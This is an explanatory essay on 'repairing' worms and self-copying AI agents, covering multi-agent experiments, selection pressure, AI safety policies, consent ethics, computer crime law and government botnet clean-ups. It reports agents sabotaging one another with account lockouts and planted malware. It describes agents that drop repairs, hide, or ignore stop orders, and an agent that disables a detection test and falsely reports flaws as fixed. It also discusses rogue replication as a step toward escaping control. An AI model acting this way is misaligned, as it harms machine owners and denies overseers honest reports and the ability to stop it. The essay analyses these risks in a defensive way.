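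Well-meaning agents can also interfere with one another. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of the same Claude model had to rewrite one shared program, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times for each of several models, for four hours at a time. With every model, the agents soon treated one another's work as deliberate obstruction. Agents locked one another's accounts, shut down rival programs and planted self-replicating malware.

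Mythos 5 ended 98% of its runs in a truce, though in some it had locked the others out first. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or did not end at all. This is a large improvement, but an agent's author cannot assume the agent will meet only models that behave like Mythos 5. In many of the truces, the agents also asked for a person to step in, and a neglected machine may have no one available to do so.

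A repairing agent could easily start such a fight. Suppose it finds a remote connection open on the dentist's server and closes it. A new contractor's maintenance agent needs the connection and reopens it. This looks to the repairing agent like an attacker undoing its repair, while the contractor's agent sees a stranger repeatedly changing the settings. Two repairing agents could also undo each other's changes if their developers disagreed about the right fix.

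Agents that share a model also tend to make the same choices. When 30 of them began building a game together, 18 gave their separate versions of the code the same name. In another test, agents had to share a job queue with limited capacity. In one run they sent it 2.4 million requests, of which it accepted 117, though nobody had told them to flood it. Welchia overloaded the Navy's network because its scanner was faulty, but a large group of identical agents might overload a network just because each reached the same conclusion about how to get its work done.

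A careful agent may avoid many mistakes that a fixed patch would make. But if the model misjudges one kind of machine, nearly every replica will probably misjudge it in the same way, and asking a second replica to check the first may not help. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues more broadly that safety in individual agents often does not carry over to groups.

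### Why copying could favour agents that stop repairing

Natural selection occurs when copies differ from one another, pass on their differences, and some of those differences help a copy spread. Self-copying agents that can edit their own code or instructions could meet all three conditions. Repair takes time and effort without helping an agent multiply, so selection would tend to remove it.

Suppose each agent in a permanent defensive population spends a fifth of its time on repairs and the rest on spreading. A variant that skips the repairs has 25% more time to spread. If an ordinary agent leaves one successor, on average, before somebody removes it or wipes the machine, the variant leaves 1.25. The ratio of variants to repairers then grows by a quarter with each generation:

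ratio after n generations = starting ratio × 1.25ⁿ

A variant that starts as one agent in a million makes up half the population after about 62 generations, or about 20 months if each generation lasts ten days. For the first 50 generations, the variant adds less than a tenth to the total number of agents, so someone who only counted agents would notice very little.

A worm that spreads once and then deletes itself is much less exposed to this risk. It needs about 23 doublings to go from one machine to ten million, and in that time the same variant's numbers relative to the repairers would grow roughly 50-fold. Unless the variant appeared among the first few copies, it would still be rare when the worm finished. Agents that patrol the internet indefinitely, like white blood cells, would go through many more generations, and so would a worm like Hajime, which had to keep reinfecting cameras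 after they lost power.

Selection would also favour agents that hide, because owners and antivirus software remove the ones they notice. A stop order would remove only the agents that obey it, leaving any that ignore it to multiply, much as altered versions of WannaCry outlived the one with the kill switch.

Fixed programs can also change in these ways, but a random fault usually just breaks the program. An agent edits its code to get past an obstacle, as the Toronto worm did, so its changes are more likely to help it spread. A hostile agent does not have to change at all, because its author can leave out the repairs from the start.

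Nobody has yet observed selection of this kind among AI agents. The Toronto runs reached seven generations at most, far fewer than the 62 in the example, and the example's figure for a variant's advantage is invented. The size of the danger depends on quantities no one has measured, including how often agents alter themselves and how faithfully their copies keep the alteration. But the direction of selection is fairly clear, and the design of the agents can remove the danger.

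| How a new agent starts | What it inherits | Could non-repairing variants take over? |
|---|---|---|
| An existing agent copies itself | Changed code and notes | Yes |
| An existing agent installs the signed original and passes on its notes | Notes | Yes, if the notes change how it behaves |
| A central service installs the signed original with no notes | Nothing | No, as long as agents cannot start others |

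The last design works because an altered agent cannot produce further copies. An agent may still go wrong, but the fault lasts only until somebody removes the agent or its permit expires. The signature check must run where the agent cannot alter it, which is also why the Toronto team kept its barriers outside the worm's machines. An agent with full control of a stranger's computer could alter a check there, so the design depends on the central service being the only thing that can start an agent. The agents then no longer replicate themselves, and the service has to reach every machine, so the design loses the benefits of a worm.

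The notes matter because one agent's false report can mislead another even if both run the original code. Anthropic tested how well Claude models cope with such reports. An agent had to make choices, such as which route to take, based on reports from four other agents, without being warned that one of them would lie. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

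A repairing agent could cheat by disabling the test that detects a flaw and then reporting the flaw as fixed. If it shared that trick with other agents as a quick way to finish, thousands of machines might be reported to the author as repaired while remaining open to attack. Agents that swap advice freely would learn faster, but the advice could be bad. An author who wanted to learn from earlier repairs, as a staged release requires, would have to gather the results centrally and check them before passing anything on.

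### Cures that pass between agents

The channels that carry bad advice between AI agents might also carry a fix. Earlier researchers had shown that a harmful instruction can spread among AI email assistants by getting each assistant to include it in the messages it sends. The instruction travels as text or images that agents already exchange and store, so it doesn't need to break into a computer.

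*Cowpox* (2025), by Yutong Wu and colleagues, proposes a defence for groups of agents that work with both images and text. It is named after the mild disease that early vaccinators used against smallpox. The defence generates a sample, called the cure, that spreads from agent to agent as the infection does. An agent that receives the cure before the infection becomes resistant, and an infected agent that receives it becomes more likely to recover. The cure is meant to lower the infection's R.

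This is a real example of something beneficial that spreads, and it avoids several of the problems with roaming agents. The cure is data with no goals, so it cannot decide to enter another network or rewrite its instructions. It moves through connections the system's operator set up, among agents the operator is responsible for. In this respect it is more like Vigilante's alerts than like Welchia.

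Such a cure also does much less than a repairing worm. It protects agents from one sort of infection and does not patch the software they run on. It reaches only agents that exchange messages with others in the group, so it could not reach the dentist's server, which has no agent. Trusting a cure is also risky, because an attacker who could pass off an infection as a cure could spread it the same way. A signature could help, provided the agents' operator controls the signature check.

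### How safety policies treat self-replication

People who work on AI safety mainly see self-replication as a warning sign. An agent that can acquire computers and copy itself onto them is hard to shut down, because somebody has to disable every copy. Researchers call this "rogue replication" when the agent acts without anyone's approval. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models for this ability, which it treats as an early step towards AI escaping human control. According to Air and colleagues, the models' success rate in these tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though the institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously.

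Over roughly the same period, two leading developers gave autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic once treated it as a threshold that would trigger stricter safeguards. A 2024 version of its policy reduced it to a checkpoint that did not require them, and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for that level of safeguards. OpenAI moved it from the list of abilities it tracks to a list for research, so it no longer delays a release. Air and colleagues record these changes without explaining them, and the companies may have concluded that other thresholds cover the same danger.

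Halstead and Righetti argue that their damage estimates give AI companies a reason to test whether models can build worms and to consider safeguards for any that can. The experts they surveyed disagreed about which safeguards and release policies would reduce the risk most. A company's policy governs its own models but does not bind somebody who downloads an open-weight model to build a worm, for good purposes or bad.

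International statements have been stricter. In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed on a set of red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The statement has no legal force and makes no exception for agents with a useful purpose. A repairing agent would cross this line if it decided for itself when to copy. It could comply by waiting for a person to approve and help with each copy, but then it could spread only as fast as that person worked.

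## Repairing a machine without its owner's consent

Even if a person approves every copy a repairing agent makes, the agent is still changing somebody else's computer. The premise about permission requires either the owner's agreement or a good enough reason to act without it. Owners can agree in several ways, and some justify much less than others.

### What counts as agreement

Express consent is agreement to run a particular program on a particular machine. Bontchev's signed invitation is the clearest example, since his virus does not enter a machine unless an administrator has asked for it.

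People can also agree in advance to a kind of change, usually by accepting terms of service. Someone who leaves automatic updates on has agreed to let the vendor choose future patches, but has not approved any particular one. How much this agreement justifies depends on whether the person could have refused and whether they would have expected the change.

Presumed consent is a guess about what the owner would say if asked. A doctor relies on it when treating an unconscious patient. Dittrich, Leder and Werner (2010), in *A Case Study in Ethical Decision Making Regarding Remote Mitigation of Botnets*, list it among the reasons for cleaning strangers' computers. In their view, many people, such as somebody's grandmother, don't know that their machines are infected or can't fix them, and would appreciate help. Leder, Werner and Martini, in *Proactive Botnet Countermeasures*, also expect that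 many users would be very grateful.

Neither group offers a survey, and most of the owners who contacted the man who altered MikroTik routers were angry. The comparison with the unconscious patient is also weak, because the dentist could agree or refuse by telephone if the worm's author knew whose server it was. Even if nine in ten owners would be grateful, a worm that entered a million machines would go against the wishes of 100,000 people.

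The remaining justification for acting without consent is to protect others. Under this argument, the owner's refusal is not decisive. If a dentist's server is attacking a hospital and the dentist says to leave it alone, nobody can presume consent any longer, but the hospital still needs protection. A worm that breaks into strangers' machines has to rely mainly on this argument.

### What Windows users had agreed to

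Microsoft's response to a hostile program called Sefnit shows how broadly a company can interpret its terms of service. Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom, grew from about 1 million users to 5.5 million in August 2013. In *Microsoft's secret battle against the Tor botnet*, O'Neill attributes this growth to Sefnit, which had installed Tor on infected computers to receive its orders.

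Microsoft's security software removed Sefnit but at first left Tor running in the background. Help Net Security's *Sefnit Trojan endangers users even after removal* reports that Microsoft decided to remove Tor too because the leftover copy did not update itself and attackers might eventually use it to get in, although nobody had yet found a serious flaw in that version. According to a Microsoft post quoted on Slashdot (2014), its security products began removing the Tor service on 27 October. In November Microsoft added the removal to a clean-up tool that it delivers through Windows Update.

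Microsoft told O'Neill that it had removed only the services that Sefnit started, and had not uninstalled Tor or stopped anyone from using it. It had also asked Tor's developers, who thought an ordinary user was very unlikely to install Tor in the same folders and run it as a service. Jacob Appelbaum, one of the developers, was still alarmed that Microsoft had so much power over people's computers. Andrew Lewman, Tor's executive director, was not alarmed. He assumed that Microsoft had removed the services through security software that people install themselves, and said that most users "opt-in" to having Microsoft keep their systems secure.

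Lewman's argument is convincing for people who had installed the security software, because they wanted it to remove what hostile programs left behind. It is less convincing for people who received the removal through Windows Update and may have thought they were getting only patches. Still, Microsoft had terms of service with these users, even if they had not read them, knew exactly which set-up it was removing, and could send a correction the same way. Someone who writes a repairing worm has no agreement with the dentist at all.

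### The argument for acting unasked

The argument for entering a machine to protect other people has four premises.

- The infected machine is harming people other than its owner.
- Nobody can reach the owner, or the owner will not act.
- The repair is small, and somebody can reverse it.
- Nothing less intrusive would work.

In 2008 Cody Pierce and Pedram Amini, researchers at the security company TippingPoint, had to decide whether to repair other people's computers without their consent. They had worked out how the computers in Kraken, a spam botnet of about 400,000 machines, looked for their command server. They registered some of the internet names that the machines would try, so the machines contacted the researchers' server. It received more than 1.8 million requests in seven days, mostly from home broadband users, eWeek reported. With one more click, Pierce said, the researchers could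 have replied with an order that cut a machine off from Kraken's operators, or with an "update" that removed Kraken.

He and Amini favoured cleaning the machines. David Endler, TippingPoint's director of security research, opposed it, and the company left the machines alone, partly because it feared liability. No worm was involved. Slashdot's *Kraken Infiltration Revives "Friendly Worm" Debate* pointed out that the researchers were using a server they could turn off. Their disagreement was therefore about consent and safety, without the added problem of a program spreading out of control.

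The premise about harm to others was easy to support in Kraken's case, since the machines were sending spam. Even if each machine did only a four-hundred-thousandth of the damage, someone who adds a little to a large harm still has some duty to stop. Dave C, a commenter on Schneier's 2008 post, compared an unpatched server to a pile of old tyres in a front yard, a minor nuisance that becomes serious when many people have one.

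But the comparison with tyres treats vulnerable machines and infected ones alike. A vulnerable machine like the dentist's server harms nobody until someone takes it over, and most owners of such machines have not yet harmed anyone. Welchia entered machines that had the flaw, whether or not Blaster had infected them. Another of Schneier's readers suggested a "caged tiger", a program that waits on its owner's computer until another machine attacks, then enters that machine and removes the worm. It would enter only machines that had demonstrably attacked someone, but it would lose much of the benefit of a repairing worm, which is to reach machines before the hostile one does.

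### Owners who do not act

The best evidence that owners may not act comes from Conficker, a hostile worm that appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched. Security companies, researchers and the organisations that run internet domains formed a group to fight it. They registered or blocked the domain names that infected computers contacted for instructions, eventually tens of thousands a day, and largely kept the worm's author from using the botnet.

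They were much less successful at cleaning the computers. In the Conficker Working Group's *Lessons Learned* (2010), members who saw this as one of the group's goals used phrases such as "absolute failure" and "barely even touched". At least five million computers were still infected. Microsoft put the number at about 3.2 million when Mark Bowden published his book about the worm in 2011. Leder and colleagues conclude from the case of Conficker, which received intense publicity, that owners will never complete a large clean-up by themselves.

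That conclusion is a little too strong. Some versions of Conficker turned off automatic updates and blocked security companies' websites, so owners who tried to remove the worm might have failed. Members of the group also said they had contacted internet providers haphazardly, and one wished the group had worked on cleaning infected computers from the start. Millions of owners failed to act, but it is unclear how many had received a direct warning that their computer was infected.

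Speed can be another reason for not asking. Leder and colleagues argue that a clean-up has to be quick because a botnet's operators, once they notice it, can order the machines to kill the removal tool. According to *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility*, for example, the operator of another botnet, Mariposa, regained control from the people who had taken it over and used the infected machines to retaliate. But this argument applies only to botnets with an active operator, so it doesn't justify failing to ask the owner of a server that has been vulnerable for two years.

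### A machine that might support a patient

Endler's main objection was that "you really don't know what you're modifying". He asked what would happen if one of the computers was running somebody's life support. Dittrich and colleagues, who asked their audience to consider a "good worm" against Conficker, quote reports that Conficker had infected critical medical equipment in American hospitals and more than 800 computers at hospitals in Sheffield.

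People on both sides can use these cases. Leder and colleagues reply that malicious software is much more likely than a clean-up to cause harm, and that some medical devices did stop working properly during Conficker outbreaks. In *Hijacking the Coreflood Botnet*, Schneier makes the same argument about Coreflood, a botnet that the American authorities had shut down under a court order. He argues that leaving it in place could also have damaged an important machine, and that it put the whole internet at risk. He was more worried about precedent, and expected the record industry to ask next for the power to disable computers it suspected of illegal file sharing.

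This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that doing nothing is safe. However, it compares total harms, and the people who benefit from a clean-up are often not the ones who bear its risks. If cleaning Kraken had crashed a hospital computer, a patient would have been harmed so that other people received less spam. The patient might have been safe before the clean-up, if the infected computer was stable.

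The Kraken researchers would also have had trouble finding out. Amini said that after the order to stop, "we never hear from the infected system again". He meant this as a sign of success, but a computer that had crashed would have gone silent too.

Cleaning Conficker would have been riskier than cleaning Kraken. Conficker's author had used encryption to stop others from controlling the worm by registering one of its domain names. Leder and colleagues knew of flaws in the worm that would in theory have let them run commands on infected machines, but they warn that such exploits can easily crash a system.

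It is also hard to make a repair both lasting and reversible. Stopping a hostile program in a camera's memory is easy to undo, because a restart restores the earlier state, including the flaw. New firmware or a new administrator password survives a restart, but most owners would not know how to reverse either, and an owner without the new password can't log in to try.

Some people would refuse to send a command to someone else's machine without consent, even if doing so would prevent more harm than it caused. Andrew Hay, of the network security company Q1 Labs, told eWeek that he could not in good conscience send any command to a machine without its user's knowledge and approval, even for the good of the internet. In *Building an Active Computer Security Ethics Community*, Dittrich, Bailey and Dietrich (2011) ask whether good results can justify research that involves controlling other people's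 computers, or whether it should never be allowed. An absolute ban seems too strict when a machine is attacking a hospital and one harmless command would stop it. But nobody in the Kraken case knew that the command was harmless on all 400,000 machines.

### Vaccines, quarantine and burning houses

Endler said that seeing a burglar break a window doesn't entitle you to break another one and go in after him. Pierce disagreed, and compared leaving Kraken alone to watching a mugging across the street and walking away. Neither comparison fits the Kraken case very well. Someone who stops a mugging acts against the mugger, while the researchers would have changed the victim's property. They also wouldn't have had to break in, because the infected computers were contacting their server. Endler's comparison fits a worm that uses an exploit much better.

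Dave C preferred to compare such repairs to firefighting. He wrote that nobody may set a fire and then stop firefighters from putting it out, and asked why an owner's consent should matter more for a dangerous server. The comparison is fair for a machine that is attacking others, but firefighters can see what they are dealing with, and they have training and public authority. The owner also knows afterwards who came in and whom to complain to. A machine that is merely vulnerable is more like a house with bad wiring, which may never catch fire, and an inspector who finds bad wiring normally writes to the owner first.

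Vaccination seems closer to a repairing worm, since it protects other people as well as the patient. But patients or their parents normally agree to it, and where a government makes a vaccine compulsory, doctors have tested it first and can usually exempt people it might harm. Vaccination can also stop an outbreak without reaching everyone. Similarly, a hostile worm stops growing once enough machines are immune, so a public authority could leave many unwilling owners alone.

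Most vaccines also don't spread. The oral polio vaccine is an exception because it contains a weakened live virus that can pass from a vaccinated child to other people, immunising some of them without their consent. In rare cases, where few people are immune, the virus circulates long enough to regain its ability to paralyse. Health authorities have accepted this risk where polio was a serious threat, but many countries without polio now use an injected vaccine that cannot spread. The oral vaccine is a precedent for a self-spreading remedy, but public authorities chose it after extensive trials and continue to monitor it.

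Quarantine restricts where people go without changing anything in their bodies. The equivalent for a computer is to limit its connection and leave its software alone. This stops the computer from harming others even if the owner never repairs it, and avoids the risk of a faulty patch. Limiting the connection can still hurt someone who depends on it, such as a patient whose monitor sends readings to a hospital, so whoever imposes the limit needs to be able to lift it quickly.

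### Entering first and asking afterwards

Some designers have tried to reduce the breach of consent by giving owners a chance to act. The waiting worm that Bonacina and colleagues modelled is based on *AntibIoTic*, a proposal by De Donno, Dragoni and colleagues (2017) for cameras and other household devices. De Donno and colleagues wanted a worm that owners would be happy to find on their devices, and they published a design but left the full implementation for later.

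AntibIoTic notifies the owner later than Bonacina and colleagues' model suggests. It first enters the device, removes any hostile programs and blocks further intrusions, then tells the owner what is wrong and how to fix it. If the owner fixes the problem, AntibIoTic leaves. If not, it tries to fix the problem itself, for instance by changing the administrator password or updating the firmware. If a restart wipes it from the device, its operators' server reinstalls it. The same server installs every new copy, using reports from existing copies about other vulnerable devices, so the operators would at least know where their program was.

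De Donno and colleagues acknowledge that AntibIoTic breaks into devices without their owners' explicit consent. Their first defence is that some countries may hold owners responsible for attacks from badly protected devices, so owners who can't secure a device themselves might welcome the help. This again presumes consent, with legal liability as the owner's reason to give it. Their second defence is openness, since they would publish the code and ideally limit the operators to shutting down the whole network or releasing a single device. These measures would give owners some reason to trust the operators, but an owner who has never heard of AntibIoTic has not consented to it.

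Entering a machine to ask for permission breaches consent, just as someone who picks a lock to leave a note about the weak lock has still entered the house without permission. The breach may be small on a smart light bulb, but the dentist's server holds patients' records, and the dentist can't easily tell whether the program read them.

The notice is not really a request for permission, either. In Bonacina and colleagues' model, an owner can install the update or wait for the worm to install it, but cannot refuse it. AntibIoTic gives device owners much the same choice, unless they can persuade an operator to release the device. An owner who has deliberately left a flaw open because the update would break something needs a way to refuse. De Donno and colleagues also don't explain how a camera without a screen would show its owner the notice, so an owner who doesn't respond may never have seen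 it.

A longer wait would give owners a fairer chance, but Bonacina and colleagues found that it also gives a hostile worm more time. Brad Templeton, commenting on Schneier's post, suggested a "red flag" worm that would warn owners and leave the repair to them. Such a worm would avoid most of the practical objections to changing strangers' machines, though he admitted that it doesn't answer the objections of principle. The worm would still have to enter the machine, which is hard to justify if someone else can deliver the same warning without entering it.

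### Warnings and quarantine by internet providers

Internet providers often know which customer is using an address, have a contract with that customer, and can limit the connection without entering any device. Leder and colleagues suggest that these contracts could allow providers to filter botnet traffic by default and give customers the right to opt out. Customers would then be consenting through terms of service, and their consent would be stronger than most consent of this kind if they knew about the filtering and could easily refuse it.

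Early evidence on warnings was encouraging but hard to interpret. In February 2013 Microsoft and Symantec took down a botnet called Bamital and notified its victims. Twelve days later, about 32% of the infected computers Microsoft had observed were no longer part of it, according to Boscovich, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit. He credited both the takedown and the warnings. But there was no similar group of unwarned owners for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the computers would have dropped out without the warnings.

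Çetin, Gañán and colleagues included a control group in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019). They worked with a medium-sized internet provider to study 220 customers whose devices were infected with Mirai. The provider quarantined some customers, so that their web browsers showed little except an explanation of the problem and how to fix it. It sent others only an e-mail and did not notify the control group. Quarantine cleared 92% of infections within 14 days, while e-mail made no observable difference. Between 58% and 74% of infections also disappeared in the control group and on two other networks where nobody had notified the owners, so the warnings may have contributed little to Bamital's 32%.

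Some customers in the trial got rid of Mirai without understanding the problem. For example, some ran antivirus software on a PC to clean an infected camera. Only 5% of those who got rid of Mirai were reinfected within five months. The sample was small and came from one provider, and Mirai is unusually easy to remove because a restart clears it. Even so, the trial is much better evidence than anyone has for a repairing worm, and it seriously weakens the claim that nothing less intrusive would work. A provider can also keep the remaining 8% in quarantine, which protects other people without any repair.

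The main obstacle is that providers have little reason to pay for quarantine, which Çetin and colleagues warn will make it hard to expand. Members of the Conficker group similarly noticed that companies could earn money by cleaning up a particular provider's network, but nobody was paying to clean up the internet as a whole. Some providers will also ignore every request. The argument for acting without consent is strongest when a device on one of their networks is attacking others and nobody else can identify its owner. Even then, the argument supports stopping the attack, which may require much less than a full repair and does not require a program that copies itself.

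Quarantine also does little for machines that are vulnerable but not infected. A provider could warn the dentist about the server, but it would be harsh to disconnect a practice that has harmed nobody.

### Making manufacturers supply the repair

Manufacturers can arrange for consent before a device is in use. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from 11 December 2027, requires makers of connected products to handle vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years. Security updates must generally be free. Where suitable for the product, they must also install automatically by default, and the owner must be able to postpone them or opt out. An owner who leaves automatic updates on has agreed to future repairs much more meaningfully than one who ignores a notice from a stranger's worm.

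A narrower British law, in force since April 2024, bans the shared factory passwords that let Mirai, Hajime and Wifatch into many devices. It also requires manufacturers to state how long they will supply security updates, but it sets no minimum period.

Neither law helps much with devices that people already own. The European duty to supply updates does not cover products sold before the December 2027 date unless somebody substantially modifies them later. It also excludes medical devices, such as the hospital's scanner, which have their own rules. A camera may outlast its support period by years, or its maker may go out of business, leaving an owner who agreed to automatic repairs with nobody to supply them.

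## What the law allows, and clean-ups run by governments

A private person who released a worm to repair abandoned cameras would commit a crime in most countries, even if the repair worked. But police forces have changed the software on a great many computers, usually with a judge's or prosecutor's approval and without asking the owners first. None of the known clean-ups used a program that copied itself.

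### Whether good motives are a defence

The main American law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a section of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Suppose a worm enters the dentist's server through its flawed file-sharing software, switches that software off, restarts the server and leaves. The worm's author has intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. If the worm also collected information, such as a list of the programs on the server, that alone is an offence. Three further offences depend on whether the worm caused damage and what its author intended.

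| What the prosecution must prove | Longest sentence for a first offence |
|---|---|
| The author sent a program and intended it to cause damage | 10 years |
| The author intended the access and was reckless about damage | 5 years |
| The author intended the access, and it caused damage and loss | 1 year |

The longer prison sentences require some further harm, such as $5,000 of losses in a year, damage to ten computers or a possible effect on somebody's medical care, and a worm could easily cause any of these.

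The law defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. Switching off file sharing makes a program unavailable, and a restart makes the whole server unavailable for a few minutes. Loss includes the reasonable cost of finding out what happened, so a consultant's bill counts even if the consultant finds that the repair was flawless. The author of a worm that only installed the vendor's patch could argue that the worm improved the server's integrity. That might be a good defense against the charges of damage, but not against a charge of entering the server and collecting information.

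Robert Morris raised a similar defence in *United States v. Morris*. His 1988 worm did far more harm than he had expected, and he argued that the government had to prove he intended the harm as well as the access. The Second Circuit disagreed. The 1984 version of the law had required the same state of mind for both the access and the harm, but the 1986 version used the word "intentionally" only once, next to "accesses". The judges concluded that Congress had dropped the second requirement deliberately.

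Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his permission, because he had accounts at several universities on the network. The court replied that he had exploited a hole in the mail program, rather than using it to send mail, and had so got into computers where he had no account. This reasoning applies to any worm that enters by an exploit. The trial judge had sentenced Morris to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Dealing with the worm had cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

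Congress has since rewritten the offence, so the ruling no longer settles every case. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *15.27 Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer*, the most serious charge now requires proof that the defendant intentionally impaired the computer. An author who sincerely meant only to help might escape that charge. For the least serious of the three offences, the author still need only have intended the access, as under the court's reading of the old law.

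Motive can also affect whether prosecutors bring a case. In 2022 the Justice Department told them not to charge people for good-faith security research, which it defined to include correcting flaws as well as finding them. The work must be designed to avoid harm to the public. This policy is the best legal argument available to a well-meaning American repairer, but the department can change it, and it does not stop a machine's owner from suing. It is also hard to see how someone could design a worm to avoid harm on machines they know nothing about.

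British law allows even less. Under the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, it is an offence to make a computer do something in order to gain access that one knows is unauthorised. The offender need not have a particular computer in mind, so not knowing where a worm went is no defence for its author. Someone who knowingly changes a computer without permission and is reckless about impairing it can go to prison for up to ten years, even if the impairment is temporary. If the act causes or risks serious damage to human welfare, such as disrupted health services, the maximum is 14 years, or life if somebody could have died. Publishing a worm's code, as Code Green's author did, can also be an offence if the publisher believes that others are likely to use it to break in.

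The British government promised in May 2026 to update the Computer Misuse Act through a National Security Bill. The CyberUp Campaign, in *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*, asked for a defence covering good-faith work such as vulnerability research and threat intelligence. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, told The Record that the proposal was "much narrower" than researchers had hoped. A worm that repairs strangers' machines goes well beyond even the work the campaigners wanted the defence to cover.

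The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty that about 80 countries have joined, is more flexible. It requires members to outlaw intentional access to a computer "without right" and intentional alteration of its data. But members may limit the access offence to people with a dishonest purpose, and the alteration offence to cases of serious harm. A country could therefore join the treaty without punishing harmless, well-meant repairs. The United States and Britain have chosen stricter laws.

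### What police have done without asking

The American law does not apply to lawfully authorised work by American law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The FBI still normally needs a judge's approval to alter private computers. Since 2016, one judge has been able to approve a remote search of hijacked computers in five or more judicial districts. Previously, the FBI would have needed a warrant in each district. The rule allows officers to search computers and seize or copy data, and prosecutors treat deleting a hostile program as a form of seizure. Officers must make reasonable efforts to tell the owners, but can do so afterwards.

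This power covers only computers that somebody has already damaged without authorization, not those that merely have a flaw. The FBI therefore could not use it on the dentist's server until an attacker had broken in.

The first large American clean-up, in 2011, was more cautious than the later ones. A federal court in Connecticut let the Justice Department replace the command servers of Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking details. When an infected American computer contacted the new servers, they sent Coreflood a command to stop running. Coreflood started again whenever the computer restarted, and received the same command again. Owners could opt out of the stop command, and the FBI removed Coreflood only from computers whose owners had agreed in writing.

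In 2019, French police removed a worm called Retadup from infected computers without waiting for the owners. The worm used the computers to mine cryptocurrency. The antivirus company Avast had worked out how the worm's command server could make each copy delete itself. With a prosecutor's approval, the gendarmerie replaced that server, which was in France, with one that triggered the deletion. Many of the cleaned computers were in Latin America.

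In January 2021 police in several countries took over the servers of Emotet, a program that criminals used to install other hostile software. German police sent infected computers a replacement that cut them off from Emotet's operators and then uninstalled itself on 25 April. The delay gave administrators three months to look for any other hostile software Emotet had installed. In 2023 the FBI used the same approach against the Qakbot botnet, sending each computer an uninstaller. The Californian broadcaster KEYT reported that the operation left any other hostile programs in place.

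The FBI's removal of web shells in April 2021 was closer to what Cheese did. Web shells are small programs that let an intruder control a server through an ordinary web connection, and attackers had left them on Microsoft Exchange mail servers. A judge in Texas allowed the FBI to enter hundreds of these servers through the web shells and delete the shells. The FBI did not patch the flaw the attackers had used to get in, so the servers could have been broken into again the same way.

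Several operations have involved routers. Most of those in the KV botnet, which Chinese state hackers used to hide their activity, were too old to receive patches, according to the Justice Department. SecurityWeek reported in 2024 that the FBI had remotely deleted the malware and changed settings on hundreds of the botnet's routers. This is the best precedent for helping abandoned devices, but the protection lasted only until the owner restarted the router, as with Hajime's.

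In another 2024 operation, the FBI used a hostile program called Moobot to delete files from the routers Moobot had infected. The Justice Department said the FBI also changed the routers' firewall rules to block remote management until the owners could take back control. The man who altered MikroTik routers had made much the same change six years earlier, without a warrant.

The FBI's deletion of PlugX shows how slow a government clean-up can be. The Justice Department obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. In that time the FBI cleaned about 4,258 American computers and networks, or roughly 30 a day. A worm that spread as fast as Code Red would infect that many in under five hours, starting from a single copy, so a clean-up this slow could not stop it.

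### The cases of 2026

In April 2026 the Justice Department announced Operation Masquerade, a clean-up of TP-Link routers that Russian military intelligence had hijacked to steal passwords. The Russians had changed the routers' settings so that requests for some websites went to false copies. The FBI sent the routers commands that collected evidence, restored the correct settings and closed the route the Russians had used to get in. This was one of the few operations to repair a weakness as well as remove an intruder's work. Owners could undo the FBI's changes with the reset button, and the FBI asked them to install the latest firmware or replace routers that no longer received updates. Officials did not say how many routers were involved, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

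In late August, CrowdStrike cut more than 15,000 computers off from Sality, a botnet that had existed since 2003. The botnet had no central command server to replace. *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026) explains that each infected computer kept a list of other machines that passed on orders. CrowdStrike filled these lists with false entries until the computers could no longer reach one another or the operator. Sality is still on the computers, but it no longer receives orders.

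It isn't clear what legal authority covered CrowdStrike's part. The Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes a joint operation in which American and European agencies seized internet domains, but mentions no warrant for changing the lists on infected computers. The exemption in American law covers agencies but doesn't mention their private partners. In practice, the FBI is unlikely to investigate a company that works alongside it.

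The most recent case, in November, involved Gootloader, a malicious program that helped criminals hold companies' data to ransom. The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reports that American authorities and their foreign partners removed it from more than 100 servers, with a court's authorization. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, and 44 American victims had lost about $28.8 million. The cleaned servers were some of the machines that spread the infection, so the operation may protect many future victims. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks infected computers, is helping internet providers find and warn other victims.

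The authorities often leave private machines unchanged. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that in March 2026 they seized servers and domains behind four botnets, which had hijacked more than three million devices, such as routers and cameras. Seizing a botnet's command servers can end the attack without any risk of breaking the hijacked devices, though it doesn't repair them.

| Clean-up | Who approved it | Machines | How owners learned of it | What remained |
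|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood, 2011 | US federal court | About 19,000 fully cleaned | Through internet providers; written consent before removal | Coreflood itself, where owners had not agreed |
| Retadup, 2019 | French prosecutor | More than 850,000 | No individual notice known | Any weakness that had let it in |
| Emotet, 2021 | Authorities in several countries | Up to 1.6 million infected | Mainly through national response teams and providers | Other hostile programs |
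| Exchange web shells, 2021 | US judge | Hundreds | E-mail or internet provider, afterwards | The original flaw |
| KV botnet, 2024 | US judge | Hundreds | Directly or through internet providers | Routers that no longer received patches |
| PlugX, 2024–25 | US judge, for American machines | About 4,258 | Internet providers | Copies on unplugged USB drives |
| TP-Link routers, 2026 | US judge | Not disclosed; more than 23 states | Internet providers | Old firmware |
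| Sality, 2026 | Courts or police for the domains; unclear for the infected machines | More than 15,000 | Response teams and providers, afterwards | Sality itself |
| Gootloader, 2026 | US court, with foreign partners | More than 100 servers | Response teams and providers | Other infected computers |

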